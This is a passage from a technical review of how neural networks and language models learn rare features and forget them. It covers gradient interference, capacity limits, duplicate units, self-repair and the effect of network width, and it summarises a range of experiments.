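To test this at larger widths, Huang and colleagues removed the rare task from training for a fixed number of steps and then put all the missing examples into a single batch, so the network saw the same total number of rare examples however long the gap was. They measured how much more of the rare task the encoder captured than a random encoder of the same width would. They needed this correction because a random encoder of width 256 captures a quarter of any feature in a 1,024-dimensional input, while one of width 32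 captures only 3%.

Longer gaps between injections reduced the final signal of the rare task at every width, but the fall was far steeper in narrow networks. Narrow networks lost nearly all of what they learned from each injection before the next, so they never made progress, while wide networks kept enough to build on. The gaps had little effect on the common tasks.

Part of the effect may come from smaller gains rather than faster forgetting. The experiment holds the number of rare examples constant, but not the number of steps that include them. A network with a gap of 1,280 steps gets one rare update in the time that a network with a gap of 64 gets 20. The training procedure caps the length of each gradient, so one large batch cannot make up for 20 separate updates. Still, measurements between injections show that the signal does decay, and faster in the narrow networks.

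Chang, Park and colleagues had already found a similar cycle in language models. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), they resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, and inserted short passages about invented entities. The probability of the correct completion jumped after each exposure and then fell again. They proposed a "learnability threshold": if a model loses everything it gained from one exposure to a fact before the next, it never learns the fact, however long training lasts.

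In the one-unit calculation, the encoder loses the same fraction of what remains at every step. The OLMo models studied by Chang and colleagues instead lost roughly the same amount with every tenfold increase in the number of steps, so forgetting slowed over time and traces lasted longer than they would under exponential decay. Chang and colleagues also found that a model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure than one with 1 billion. Larger models may therefore accumulate rare facts partly because they learn more from each example, in addition to any advantage in retaining it.

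### Tests in language models

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo models of five sizes (4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters) on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining text. Most of the difference in size came from width. They inserted examples of two artificial tasks into this text and could control exactly how often each task appeared.

Both tasks used 100 randomly chosen tokens, each with a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens were followed by a third that indicated whether the first had the lower value. For example, "address analyze pony" meant that "address" had a lower value than "analyze", because "pony" stood for "true". In the modular addition task, the third token's value was the sum of the first two, minus 100 if the sum was 100 or more. Half of the 10,000 possible pairs never appeared in training,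 so a model could do well on them only by working out the hidden values. The frequency of task examples in training ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

Larger models learned rarer versions of both the comparison task and modular addition. When the comparison task appeared 10 to 100 times per batch, models of all sizes reached about the same task loss for a given loss on ordinary text, so the larger models' only advantage was that they learned faster. At one example per batch, task loss levelled off in one smaller model after another while the larger models kept improving. On modular addition, only the larger models trained on frequent examples went from memorising the training pairs to solving new ones.

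The larger models also represented the tasks better internally. In models that had learned the comparison task, a single direction in the first layer's output encoded the hidden order of the tokens. Replacing the value along that direction with another example's value changed the model's answer in the predicted way 96% of the time, so the model was using the feature. Larger models developed this feature sooner. When 100 examples arrived together every 100 batches, they also lost less of the task between injections.

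Huang and colleagues computed a task direction, the gradient of the comparison loss over all 10,000 pairs, and compared it with the gradient from ordinary text in the same batch. The cosine between the two was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and 0.00008 ± 0.02 in the 1-billion-parameter model, where the gradients were nearly perpendicular. The researchers attribute the larger value to random collisions between ordinary text and the task.

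This is the most direct evidence for the gradient mechanism, but it supports less of the theory than it first appears to, partly because overwriting requires a negative cosine under the inner-product rule. If 0.10 is a signed average, ordinary text slightly helped the small model overall, and only fluctuations around that average could have done harm.

The cosine also ignores the length of the gradient from common tasks, which is what the theory's bound concerns. Cosines tend to shrink as the number of parameters grows, because unrelated directions are closer to right angles in a larger space. Each first-layer unit received 192 inputs in the 20-million-parameter model and 2,048 in the 1-billion-parameter model. For the same number of units, this difference alone would make chance cosines about 3.3 times smaller, and the measured spread of cosines was 4.5 times smaller. Size may well reduce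 interference this way, but it could do so even if the larger model had learned the common data no better.

Finally, Huang and colleagues measured gradients only on the first-layer units where the task gradient was largest. This was reasonable because their tests had shown that this layer affected the task's answers the most. But a model can also lose the task through changes in later layers that use the hidden order, which these measurements don't cover.

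Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) provide clearer evidence of conflict in *FOGO*, although they tested an image classifier of only one size. They trained it on ten image classes, five of which had only a tenth of their usual examples. The gradients for the common and rare classes pointed in opposing directions throughout training. At first the combined update mostly followed the common classes. After about 200 steps, when the loss on the common classes had levelled off, it shifted towards the rare ones. The residual account predicts this sequence, since the common gradients should weaken once the network has learned the common data.

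### The same threshold without gradients

The existence of a critical model size for learning rare facts does not by itself show that gradient interference is responsible. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) independently found such a threshold and explained it without reference to gradients. They trained language models on web text mixed with invented biographies. With the proportion of biographies fixed, small models recalled almost none of the facts, while models above a certain size recalled most of them. Longer training barely helped, and a model with 70 million parameters still scored close to zero after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

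In their theory, a well-trained model uses its limited storage where it reduces the average loss the most. A fact is worth storing only if it appears often enough that storing it reduces the loss more than using the same storage for web text would. As a model grows, each added unit of storage reduces the web-text loss by less, so rarer facts become worth storing. The theory predicts that the minimum frequency at which a fact is worth storing falls with model size as a power law with an exponent of about 1.28. The experiments gave an exponent of 1.15.

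This is the same ranking as Huang and colleagues' utilities, and it implies, surprisingly, that a model can learn more from fewer biographies. Gu and colleagues confirmed this. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies, but its accuracy rose to 37% when they discarded half of them at random, so that each remaining one appeared more often.

The theory assumes that training finds the best possible allocation, so it does not describe how a model fails to store a rare fact. Gradient interference could produce the allocation. The injection experiments are important here because the rare task has the same long-run frequency at every gap, so an account based only on the best allocation predicts no effect of timing.

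### When the rare data never returns

Huang and colleagues' larger models only need to retain a rare feature until it next appears in the training data. Nguyen and colleagues describe the repeated sampling in ordinary training as implicit replay because it keeps restoring what other updates have weakened. If the bilingual model were then trained only on English, its French would get no such replay.

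In the worked example, the rare feature's utility is zero without rare examples. At width 5, no gradient opposes the common feature worth 0.02, so any small disturbance grows until that feature replaces the rare one in the fifth direction. At width 6, the encoder has already captured every common feature, so more training on the same common tasks doesn't overwrite the rare feature. But if the new stage also introduces a task with one feature worth 0.3, the best encoder of width 6 replaces the rare feature with the new one, and keeping both requires width 7.

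Small residuals on the old common data are therefore not enough to protect rare features in a later stage. Gradients in that stage depend on the residuals on the new data, which may be large in a network of any size. For the bilingual model, English legal documents or a new objective such as reinforcement learning could produce strong gradients even if the model were very wide.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured what happens to a model's memory of text that does not reappear in training. They repeated the 50-billion-token midtraining stage of OLMo 2 1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, but replaced a small part of the data with their own documents. Each document had a partner of similar length and difficulty, and a coin toss decided which of the two went into training. They compared the resulting model with the original,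 which was trained on the same data apart from the replacements. They measured the effect of training on a document by how much more its likelihood rose than its partner's.

Documents that appeared once, in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates, kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of the stage, while those placed after update 20,000 kept 82%. But the learning rate fell steadily during the stage, so the early documents had a peak effect of 0.084 and the late ones only 0.022. The larger peak offset the greater loss, so both groups had almost the same effect at the end, and anyone who looked only at the final model would have concluded that it had forgotten nothing.

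The later stages (supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and two rounds of reinforcement learning) then together left 89% of the remaining average effect in place, although they did not include the documents either. So the absence of old data does not determine how much a model forgets. The amount of further training, its learning rate and its content probably all matter, and the experiment does not separate them. The average also hides some change, because the documents with the strongest effect before these stages were often not the ones with the strongest effect afterwards.

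Retaining a document is also a stricter test than retaining a feature. Banaei and colleagues found that the model also assigned higher probability to scientific papers that were in neither model's training data, because it had trained on other papers from the same source. Related data can thus refresh part of what a model learned from a document. A feature that many kinds of text share may never be completely absent from a later training stage, even if the examples it was first learned from are absent.

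Neither of these results compares models of different sizes. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) varied both model size and the timing of exposure, but in separate experiments. They inserted passages, biographies and test questions into pretraining data. Models with 8 billion parameters memorised the insertions after fewer repetitions than models with 1 billion, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' account of data that keeps returning. In other runs, the insertions appeared only in the first quarter of training, and the final model had not memorised them. The timing runs all used models with 1 billion parameters, so they cannot show whether a larger model would have kept the material.

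*A Deafening Silence* (2026) compares forgetting across different sizes of Pythia language models during continued training. Forgetting fell from 3.1 nats (a unit of loss) in the model with 160 million parameters to 0.10 in the one with 12 billion. But this comparison can mislead, because all the models trained on the same number of new tokens, so the larger ones received far fewer tokens per parameter. When the experimenters extended the training, the large models forgot as well, so size had delayed forgetting but not prevented it.

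Size could still help indirectly, by improving how well the model learns the material before the later stage begins. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that mixing some of the fine-tuning data into pretraining made a model forget that data less when it later trained on something else. A public OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on chemistry text, showed the same pattern, forgetting least about the examples it had already predicted well after pretraining. If larger models learn rare features more thoroughly during pretraining, those features may better survive the next stage. This benefit would come from reduced interference during pretraining, even if later updates interfered just as much.

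## What do spare capacity and duplicate copies protect?

Under the capacity explanation, an old feature can survive even strong gradients from new data in two ways, which people often conflate as "redundancy". The bilingual model could have unused capacity and store English legal vocabulary in parameters that its French does not depend on. Or it could have copies of the same French feature in several places.

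Duplicate copies reduce spare capacity, because a unit that carries a second copy of a French feature is not free for anything new. A network with many free units, in turn, may hold only one copy of each feature. Spare capacity helps if training puts the new information in the unused part of the network, while duplicate copies help if the damage affects only some of them.

### Unused room in a linear model

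The linear model from the worked example with two inputs also shows what unused room can do. As before, it starts with $w = a$ and gives a response of exactly 1 to the old input $a$, which has length 1. Now let $w$ have $d$ parameters, and train the model on $T$ new inputs that point in random directions, all with a target of 0, until it fits them all. Training removes the part of $a$ that lies within the space they span, $Pa$, and leaves the rest:

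$$w = a - Pa, \qquad a \cdot w = 1 - \|Pa\|^2$$

A random set of $T$ directions contains on average a fraction $T/d$ of the squared length of any fixed vector, so the old response keeps on average $1 - T/d$ of its size.

| New inputs $T$ | Response kept, $d$ = 1,000 | Response kept, $d$ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.90 |

Low interference and spare capacity are closely linked here because the number of independent directions, $d$, determines both the model's capacity and the typical overlap between inputs. A single new input whose overlap with $a$ is $c$ reduces the old response to $1 - c^2$. For random directions, $c^2$ averages $1/d$, so at $d$ = 1,000 a typical overlap is about 0.03 and each new input removes about a thousandth of the response. Finding that gradients are closer to right angles in a wider network therefore does not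 show that its better memory comes from lower interference rather than greater capacity.

Unused capacity does not protect old responses by itself. After 500 new inputs, half of the old response is gone, even though 500 directions are still unused. Some setting of $w$ fits all the new inputs and keeps the old response at exactly 1, but gradient descent does not find it, because the new loss does not depend on the response to $a$. If training also holds the old response at 1, the model loses nothing until the new inputs fill the space, although the weights have to grow to about 1.4 times their original length at $T$ = 500 and 10 times at $T$ = 990. Forgetting therefore begins with the first new example unless something protects the old outputs, in which case it should begin abruptly when capacity runs out.

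A target of 0 is also a mild case. If the new targets are instead +1 or −1 at random, the old response still averages $1 - T/d$, but with a random error of about $\sqrt{T/(d-T)}$. This error is 0.1 after 10 inputs and 1.0 after 500, when it is twice the average remaining response.

Real data are also concentrated in some directions more than others. Suppose that English text occupies only 50 of the 1,000 directions. A million English examples do no harm to the French feature if it lies outside those 50, but 50 examples can be enough to remove it if it lies inside them. We therefore can't tell much about a network's spare capacity from its parameter count unless we also know which directions the new data occupy.

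Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, derived the exact average forgetting for a sequence of tasks in linear models of this kind. The same fraction appears in their formulas as $r = 1 - n/p$, for $n$ examples per task and $p$ parameters, and forgetting falls to zero as $p$ grows. This is partly because larger models learn less of the first task, so they have less to forget. Without noise, training on that task removes only a fraction $n/p$ of the model's initial error on it, which is 5% with 50 examples and 1,000 parameters. Goldfarb and Hand (2025), in *Analysis of Overparameterization in Continual Learning under a Linear Model*, avoid this problem by proving, for two tasks modelled on shuffled-pixel benchmarks, that a sufficiently overparameterised linear model still has a low error on the first task after training on the second.

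### The capacity of language models

Earlier studies estimated that language models can store 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters can store 12 to 24 million bits, or about 1.5 to 3 megabytes. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, start from this estimate and argue that a model trained close to its limit must forget in order to learn.

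They first trained models of this size on mixtures of English and Spanish until the loss stopped improving. No mixture gave a low loss on both languages. Both languages were present throughout training, so the order of training cannot explain this result. The limit seems to be the size of the model.

They then fine-tuned two 6-million-parameter models on Spanish. One had been pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter (about 120 million tokens), which is close to the most efficient use of training compute. The other had been pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter (about 100 billion). During fine-tuning, a penalty discouraged changes in each model's predictions on text the model had generated beforehand, which is a form of replay. The first model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the second could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, and the strength of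 the penalty set the trade-off.

The penalty makes this a better test of capacity than ordinary fine-tuning, where a model may forget because nothing in the new loss protects its old outputs, as in the linear model with 500 unused directions. If the model still forgets with the penalty, that suggests it cannot easily reduce the new loss while keeping its old outputs.

Marek and colleagues varied pretraining length and model size separately. At a fixed size, longer pretraining led to more forgetting. To compare sizes, they stopped pretraining each model at the same loss, so that the larger models did not start out better at English. The larger models forgot less. With a weak penalty on changes to the old outputs, every model reached the target loss on Spanish but forgot severely. A strong penalty reduced forgetting, but the small and heavily trained models then failed to reach the target within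 100 passes through the data. So a model below a certain size lacks the capacity to learn the new material without losing some of the old, even with the penalty.

Another set of runs trained models on educational web text and then on mathematics. Larger models again forgot less at the same pretraining loss, but the penalty reduced forgetting far more than size did.

The matched comparison doesn't separate the effect of model size from that of training length. A larger model reaches a given loss after fewer tokens, so the larger models had also trained on fewer tokens per parameter. Their advantage could come from this shorter training, since under a rival explanation, long pretraining makes a model fragile by leaving it in a sharper region of the loss landscape. Marek and colleagues also acknowledge that they inferred capacity from size and loss instead of measuring how much information the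 models stored, and that most of their models had at most 46 million parameters.

The lightly trained model had spare capacity only because training had not yet filled it, and more English would have continued to fill it. The estimate of 2 to 4 bits gives even this model only 0.1 to 0.2 bits of storage per training token.

*Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) examines a language model's memory vectors, which its feed-forward layers combine to produce their outputs. As pretraining went on, models drew on a narrower set of these vectors, and they then learned less from new text and forgot more. Artificially raising the activity of little-used vectors improved both learning and retention, though not to the level of models from earlier in pretraining. At least some of the difficulty therefore came from unused capacity rather than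 a lack of capacity.

### Duplicate features in trained networks

Some wide networks make duplicate copies without being explicitly trained to. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers and then, without retraining, set all but a random subset of the units in the last hidden layer to zero. Subsets above a certain size still classified almost all the training images correctly.

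| Task | Units in the layer | Units needed | Separate subsets that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even handwritten digits | 512 | about 50 | about 10 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs in 10 classes) | 512 | about 100 | about 5 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) | 1,024 | about 200 | about 5 |

Doimo and colleagues call these subsets clones. The units in a clone together carry the same information as the whole layer, so individual units need not duplicate one another. A linear map from one clone could reconstruct the full layer's activations almost perfectly, and the small remaining errors were almost independent of each other. As the subsets grew, their excess test error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of units, as it would if each clone were an independent measurement of the same features.

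Clones appeared only when the network was wide throughout, trained with weight decay, and trained until it made no errors on the training data. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, even a layer of 8,192 units developed no clones, and the network still misclassified about 8% of its training images. Pretraining a language model resembles the ImageNet case more than the others, because the loss on varied text stays well above zero. Wholesale duplication therefore seems unlikely in language models, although individual features may still repeat.

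Repeated features do not always serve as backups for each other. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* found that different parameters support the same fact when the model uses it for different tasks, so if one task loses its encoding of a fact, another task's encoding may not help. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* describes an image model in which a feature for flat surfaces, such as floors, had faded from the last layer by the fifth task. A feature for the same concept in a middle layer was important for the fifth task. The paper suggests that future methods could use such a feature to restore the faded one, but does not test this.

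### What copies can absorb

How much protection copies give depends on the kind of damage. Suppose $k$ identical units carry a feature, each contributes $1/k$, and the total response is 1. If something disturbs each contribution independently by a relative error $\varepsilon_i$ of typical size $\sigma$, the response becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{k}(1+\varepsilon_i) = 1 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\varepsilon_i$$

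Independent errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only as $\sqrt{k}$. The total error is typically about $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, so a hundred copies reduce it to a tenth of what it would be with one copy.

This depends on the disturbance shrinking along with the contributions. Each contribution is the product of an incoming and an outgoing weight, and weight decay tends to make the two equal in size. A single unit would then have two weights of 1, whereas each of 100 copies would have two weights of 0.1. The effect of several disturbances on the total response is as follows:

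| Change to the weights | Error with 1 unit | Error with 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise, 1% of each weight | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| Independent noise of size 0.01 on each weight | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| One gradient step against the feature | 2% | 2% |
| Every weight lowered by 0.01 | 2% | 19% |

The benefit disappears when the noise has a fixed size. A disturbance of 0.01 is 1% of the single unit's weights but 10% of each copy's, and this tenfold increase relative to the weights exactly offsets the cancellation.

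A gradient aimed at the feature pushes every copy equally in the same direction, so the changes don't cancel. The third row assumes plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 and an error of 1. The last row is closer to AdamW, which rescales small gradients. With AdamW, a feature spread over 100 copies is therefore easier to remove than a feature in one unit.

Exact copies of a unit don't reduce drift, which comes from random variation between updates. The copies receive identical gradients on every batch, so even the random part of each update moves them together. People who enlarge networks by copying units have to deal with this. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) describes the usual method, which splits a unit into identical copies and divides the outgoing weights among them, so that the network computes the same function as before. *Net2Net*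 (2015) recommends adding a little noise to the new copies if the training procedure has no other randomness to separate them, since otherwise they cannot learn different functions. Copies provide the $\sqrt{k}$ benefit only if they differ enough to receive different updates while still carrying the same feature.

Splitting units in this way can even speed up directed change. The incoming weights keep their full size while the outgoing weights shrink to $1/k$. For a unit whose two weights were both 1, the tangent kernel of the response with itself rises from 2 to $k + 1/k$. With ten copies it is 10.1, so the same gradient step changes the response about five times as much. *Maximization of Learning Speed in the Motor Cortex Due to Neuronal Redundancy* similarly reports that, in a mathematical model of the brain, redundant neurons made the system both more robust to neural noise and faster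 to learn.

Duplicate copies should protect a feature well against the deletion of a few units or against independent rounding errors in the weights. Continued training is quite different from both because one loss drives all the updates.

### Self-repair in language models

Language models can also compensate for a disabled part with other parts that are not exact copies of it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. They disabled its attention layers, which move information between tokens, one at a time by replacing each layer's output with its output from a different prompt. They then measured how much each later layer added to the predicted token's logit, its raw score before conversion to a probability. When they disabled a middle layer, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

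The model had trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off units and so encourages backups. It also never loses a layer in normal use, so it was unclear why this compensation developed. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent may occasionally break parts of a network during training, which would favour networks that tolerate such failures. If they are right, this would be directly relevant to why learned features survive.

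The 70% includes two responses. Some later attention layers contributed more than before, as a backup would. Some late feed-forward layers normally lower the score of the leading token, and they lowered it less when the attention layer stopped raising it. This second response can look like repair even though it preserves nothing. Suppose a component adds 1.0 to the score of the right answer and a later unit always subtracts 40% of whatever the component adds, for a net effect of 0.6. Deleting the component removes both the addition and the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.6 instead of 1.0. By the usual measure, the network has repaired 40% of the damage, even though it has lost the component's entire net effect.

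Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what researchers call self-repair is of this kind. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false and found one or two units in each that carried slightly more than half of the answer signal. They weakened and then reversed this signal in steps, rather than deleting the units. A backup that switches on after a failure should not respond until the signal has fallen far enough, but most of the later units they tested responded in proportion to the change. Of 81 such units, 68 had a reliable response, and 52 of these worked against the signal even in the undamaged model. The selection favoured units with a clear connection to words for truth or falsity, so the proportions may not hold for whole networks.

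Layers often oppose each other in normal operation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer partly reversed what the previous one had just written and adjusted the correction to the strength of the previous layer's output.

Other results look more like true backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines GPT-2 small, an early language model whose attention layers are made up of 144 separate parts called heads. Three heads do most of the copying of the right name in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Eight known backup heads seem unimportant when they are removed one at a time from the intact model. Ranking heads by how much their contribution grows after the three main heads are removed identifies the eight much better, with a score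 of 0.94 against 0.60 for one-at-a-time removal, where 0.5 is chance. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads in the same model on this task and found that seven followed their straight-line rule, all seven as standing opposition. The disagreement is partly over what counts as a backup, since a head's contribution also grows when its opposition weakens.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) found in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* that self-repair decreases with model size on the same kind of sentence, which is evidence against self-repair as the reason larger models keep more. They disabled name-copying heads in six Pythia models until the direct loss was 0.5 logits in each, then measured how much of that loss reached the output.

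| | 410 million parameters | 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Loss restored by the rest of the model | 0.55 | about 0.12 |
| Loss that reached the output | none (a gain of 0.05) | about 0.38 |
| Normal opposition to the right name | 1.1 logits | 0.2 logits |

The small model recovered mainly because it had more opposition that could be released. The backup response also shrank with model size. In a related test, other attention heads compensated for about 80% of the loss that remained after this release in the smallest model, but only 9% in the largest. Gupta and colleagues saw the same trend in a second model family, and also when they damaged the heads by rounding their weights to low precision. These results cover one narrow skill, but they count against the assumption that larger language models are generally better at compensating for damaged parts.

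Self-repair experiments also may not show how forgetting works, because they damage one part of a network and leave the rest unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the backups and the opposing units at the same time as the part they respond to.

### Tests of copying and widening

No published experiment appears to show that duplication by itself makes a feature survive later training. The closest is *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, in which Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026) copied every unit in the feed-forward layers of Gemma 3, a language model with 1 billion parameters. They halved the outgoing weights so that the enlarged model began with exactly the same outputs as the original. They then froze the original weights and fine-tuned the copies on a new task.

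The enlarged model learned the new tasks about as well as an ordinary fine-tuned model and kept almost all of its score on WinoGrande, a two-choice test of common sense. Ordinary fine-tuning on translation or on judging whether one sentence follows from another cut the score to nearly zero. Guessing would score about 50%, so the ordinary fine-tuned model had probably stopped answering in the expected form, and the drop may reflect suppressed knowledge as well as lost knowledge.

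Freezing could explain some of the protection, but not all of it. Half of each unit's old output came from weights that could not change, yet when Adila and colleagues froze the original model and added new layers that started at zero, the model forgot severely. That comparison changed both the location and the initial values of the new parameters. In a variant for mathematics, the original incoming weights could also change, and forgetting increased slightly with the number of enlarged layers. A clean test would copy the units that carry a feature, train every weight, and compare the result with a network that has the same number of extra units but no copies.

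Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, present evidence that networks can forget more when they encode a regularity separately in several places than when they encode it once. Their simplest example is the function $y = |x|$, which is equally steep on both sides of zero. They built one network by hand to represent this symmetry directly, and trained others to learn the function by gradient descent. They then trained all of the networks only on positive inputs, gradually reducing the slope from 1 to 0.25 and restoring it, and repeated this 20 times. If a network uses one mechanism for both sides, restoring the slope on the right also restores it on the left. On negative inputs, the hand-built network stayed close to the original function, while the others got much worse.

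Lehman and Stanley found the same difference in small networks that draw pictures, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple. The better-organised networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Lehman and Stanley then added free units to every layer of these networks, with outgoing weights so close to zero that the pictures did not change. In every task tested, the networks forgot more when they had more added units.

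The linear model suggests the opposite because its new directions reduce the overlap between old and new inputs. In a picture network, an added unit can be active across the whole image, so training on the skull's mouth can also change what the unit contributes elsewhere. The added unit gives gradient descent another way to fit the new pixels without preserving the picture's structure.

The well-organised networks lost their advantage when the new data broke the regularity, as when the experimenters painted an X on one side of the skull. The advantage shrank when the slope changed in one large jump. The networks were tiny, and their old and new tasks shared a structure that a single mechanism could capture. Free units might still help with unrelated new material, as Marek and colleagues' results suggest for Spanish.

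## Do larger networks forget less?

The interference and capacity explanations both predict that larger networks should forget less, but experiments comparing networks of different sizes have produced conflicting results. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how far the networks' features moved during training, and most of the rest comes from differences in what the experimenters held equal when they compared small and large networks.

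### Width and depth in small image classifiers

Mirzadeh and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that wider networks forget less. They trained small two-layer networks to recognise digits in five successive tasks, rotating the images by a further 22.5 degrees for each new task. The networks went through each task's data five times.

| Units per layer | Accuracy just after learning a task | Average forgetting |
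|---|---|---|
| 32 | 95.5% | 36.9 points |
| 128 | 96.0% | 31.5 points |
| 512 | 96.4% | 29.6 points |
| 2,048 | 96.6% | 26.7 points |

The wider networks learned each task slightly better, so their lower forgetting was not a result of having learned less. Relative forgetting also fell, from roughly 39% to 28%. On a sequence of 20 photograph classification tasks, making the network eight times wider reduced average forgetting from 37.3 to 29.4 points. But these gains are modest for so much extra size. The widest digit network has about 220 times as many parameters as the narrowest but still lost 26.7 points.

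Extra depth did not reduce forgetting, and often increased it. A digit network with two layers of 256 units forgot 31.4 points, while one with eight layers of 128 units, and slightly fewer parameters, forgot 35.4. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that deeper networks make larger changes to their early layers. The gradient for an early layer is a product that includes the weights of every later layer, so it can grow with each added layer. By the fifth task, the first-layer gradient was almost three times as large in an eight-layer network as in a two-layer one.

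"Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically" offers three reasons why width might help: gradients for different tasks are closer to perpendicular, more of the gradient's entries are near zero, and the parameters end up closer to the first task's solution. The evidence on angles is weaker than it looks because the paper measures each task's gradient at that task's own solution, whereas the inner-product rule needs both gradients at the same parameter values. A gradient is also close to zero at a solution, so its direction there is little guide to the training steps that caused the forgetting. The evidence on distance is that, after each new task, the wider networks were closer to the first solution, relative to the size of their weights. This result has held up better, and later work built on it.

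### Training each task for longer

Two years earlier, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) found in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* that width had almost no effect on forgetting. They trained three kinds of image classifier on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. Wider networks were more accurate on each task, but their accuracy on the first task fell by about the same percentage across a roughly tenfold range of parameter counts. The networks went through the data about 30 times per task, enough to classify every training image correctly, whereas Mirzadeh and colleagues stopped after five.

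In *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) found that wider two-layer networks forgot less on rotated digits, and that their weights moved less relative to their starting size. Extra width also reduced forgetting in larger image classifiers when training on each task stopped after a few passes, but not when it continued until the network had learned the task fully. The weights of these classifiers still moved a long way, even at widths beyond those used in practice.

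Wenger and colleagues argue that the briefly trained classifiers forgot less mainly because they had learned less, which left a smaller gap between peak and final accuracy. Average forgetting can be misleading in this way, but learning less cannot explain Mirzadeh and colleagues' results, because their wider networks had learned more.

### Lazy and rich training

Graldi and colleagues reconcile these results by looking at how much the features change. In the lazy regime, each unit responds to an input almost as it did before training, and the output changes because many tiny shifts add up. In the rich regime, what units respond to changes.

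A simple calculation shows why width can make a network lazy. Suppose a layer has $N$ units with activations of about 1, and the output adds them up with weights of +1 or −1 and divides by $\sqrt{N}$. The division keeps the output at a moderate size before training, when the terms partly cancel. To raise the output by 1, training can shift every activation by a small amount $\delta$ in the direction of its output weight. These shifts don't cancel, so the output rises by $N\delta/\sqrt{N}$, and each unit needs to move only

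$$\delta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

This scaling is called the neural tangent parameterization. It is equivalent to the default in PyTorch, software that many researchers use to build networks, so an ordinary network becomes lazier as it gets wider.

The alternative is the maximal update parameterization, or μP, which divides the output by a further factor that grows with $\sqrt{N}$. The two methods match at a width of 64 in Graldi and colleagues' experiments, so the extra factor is

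$$\gamma_0\sqrt{N/64}$$

With $\gamma_0 = 1$, every unit must move by 0.125 in the calculation above, whatever the width. A smaller $\gamma_0$ reduces this movement in proportion, so $\gamma_0$ controls where training falls between the lazy regime (near 0) and the rich regime (at 1). The learning rate rises with the square of the extra factor, so the output learns at about the same speed.

| Width | Shift per unit, ordinary scaling | Shift per unit, μP with $\gamma_0 = 1$ | $\gamma_0$ at which μP matches ordinary scaling |
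|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 256 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 1,024 | 0.031 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Widening an ordinary network therefore both adds units and lowers $\gamma_0$. Comparing the two methods separates these effects. A network with 4,096 units has the same number of parameters and can represent the same functions under either method, so capacity cannot explain any difference in how much it forgets.

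### Forgetting and feature movement on Split-CIFAR10

Graldi and colleagues used the Split-CIFAR10 benchmark, which divides the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each. They trained image classifiers on the tasks in turn, with five passes and a separate output layer for each task, and measured relative forgetting. Under ordinary scaling, wider networks forgot less. Under μP with $\gamma_0 = 1$, width did not reduce forgetting, and the wider networks had nearly the same results as one another.

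The researchers then varied $\gamma_0$ at each width. Forgetting was low and nearly constant up to a $\gamma_0$ of about 0.1 and then rose sharply. They also measured how far features moved during later training by comparing which images each layer represented as similar before and after it. Feature movement followed almost the same curve as forgetting. Across all the widths and values of $\gamma_0$, networks whose features moved further forgot more.

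Greater width reduced forgetting only below the threshold. By the calculation in the table, an ordinary network needs about 6,400 units per layer to reach a $\gamma_0$ of 0.1. The networks in most experiments on width would therefore be on the steep part of the curve, where each increase in width takes them closer to the lazy regime.

Lazy networks learn new tasks less well because their features cannot move. As $\gamma_0$ rose towards 0.1, the networks became much better at each new task and forgot only a little more. Above 0.1, they improved little on new tasks and forgot much more. Average accuracy at the end of the sequence was therefore highest near 0.1 at every width. When the researchers instead trained on all ten classes together, more feature learning and more width both improved accuracy throughout.

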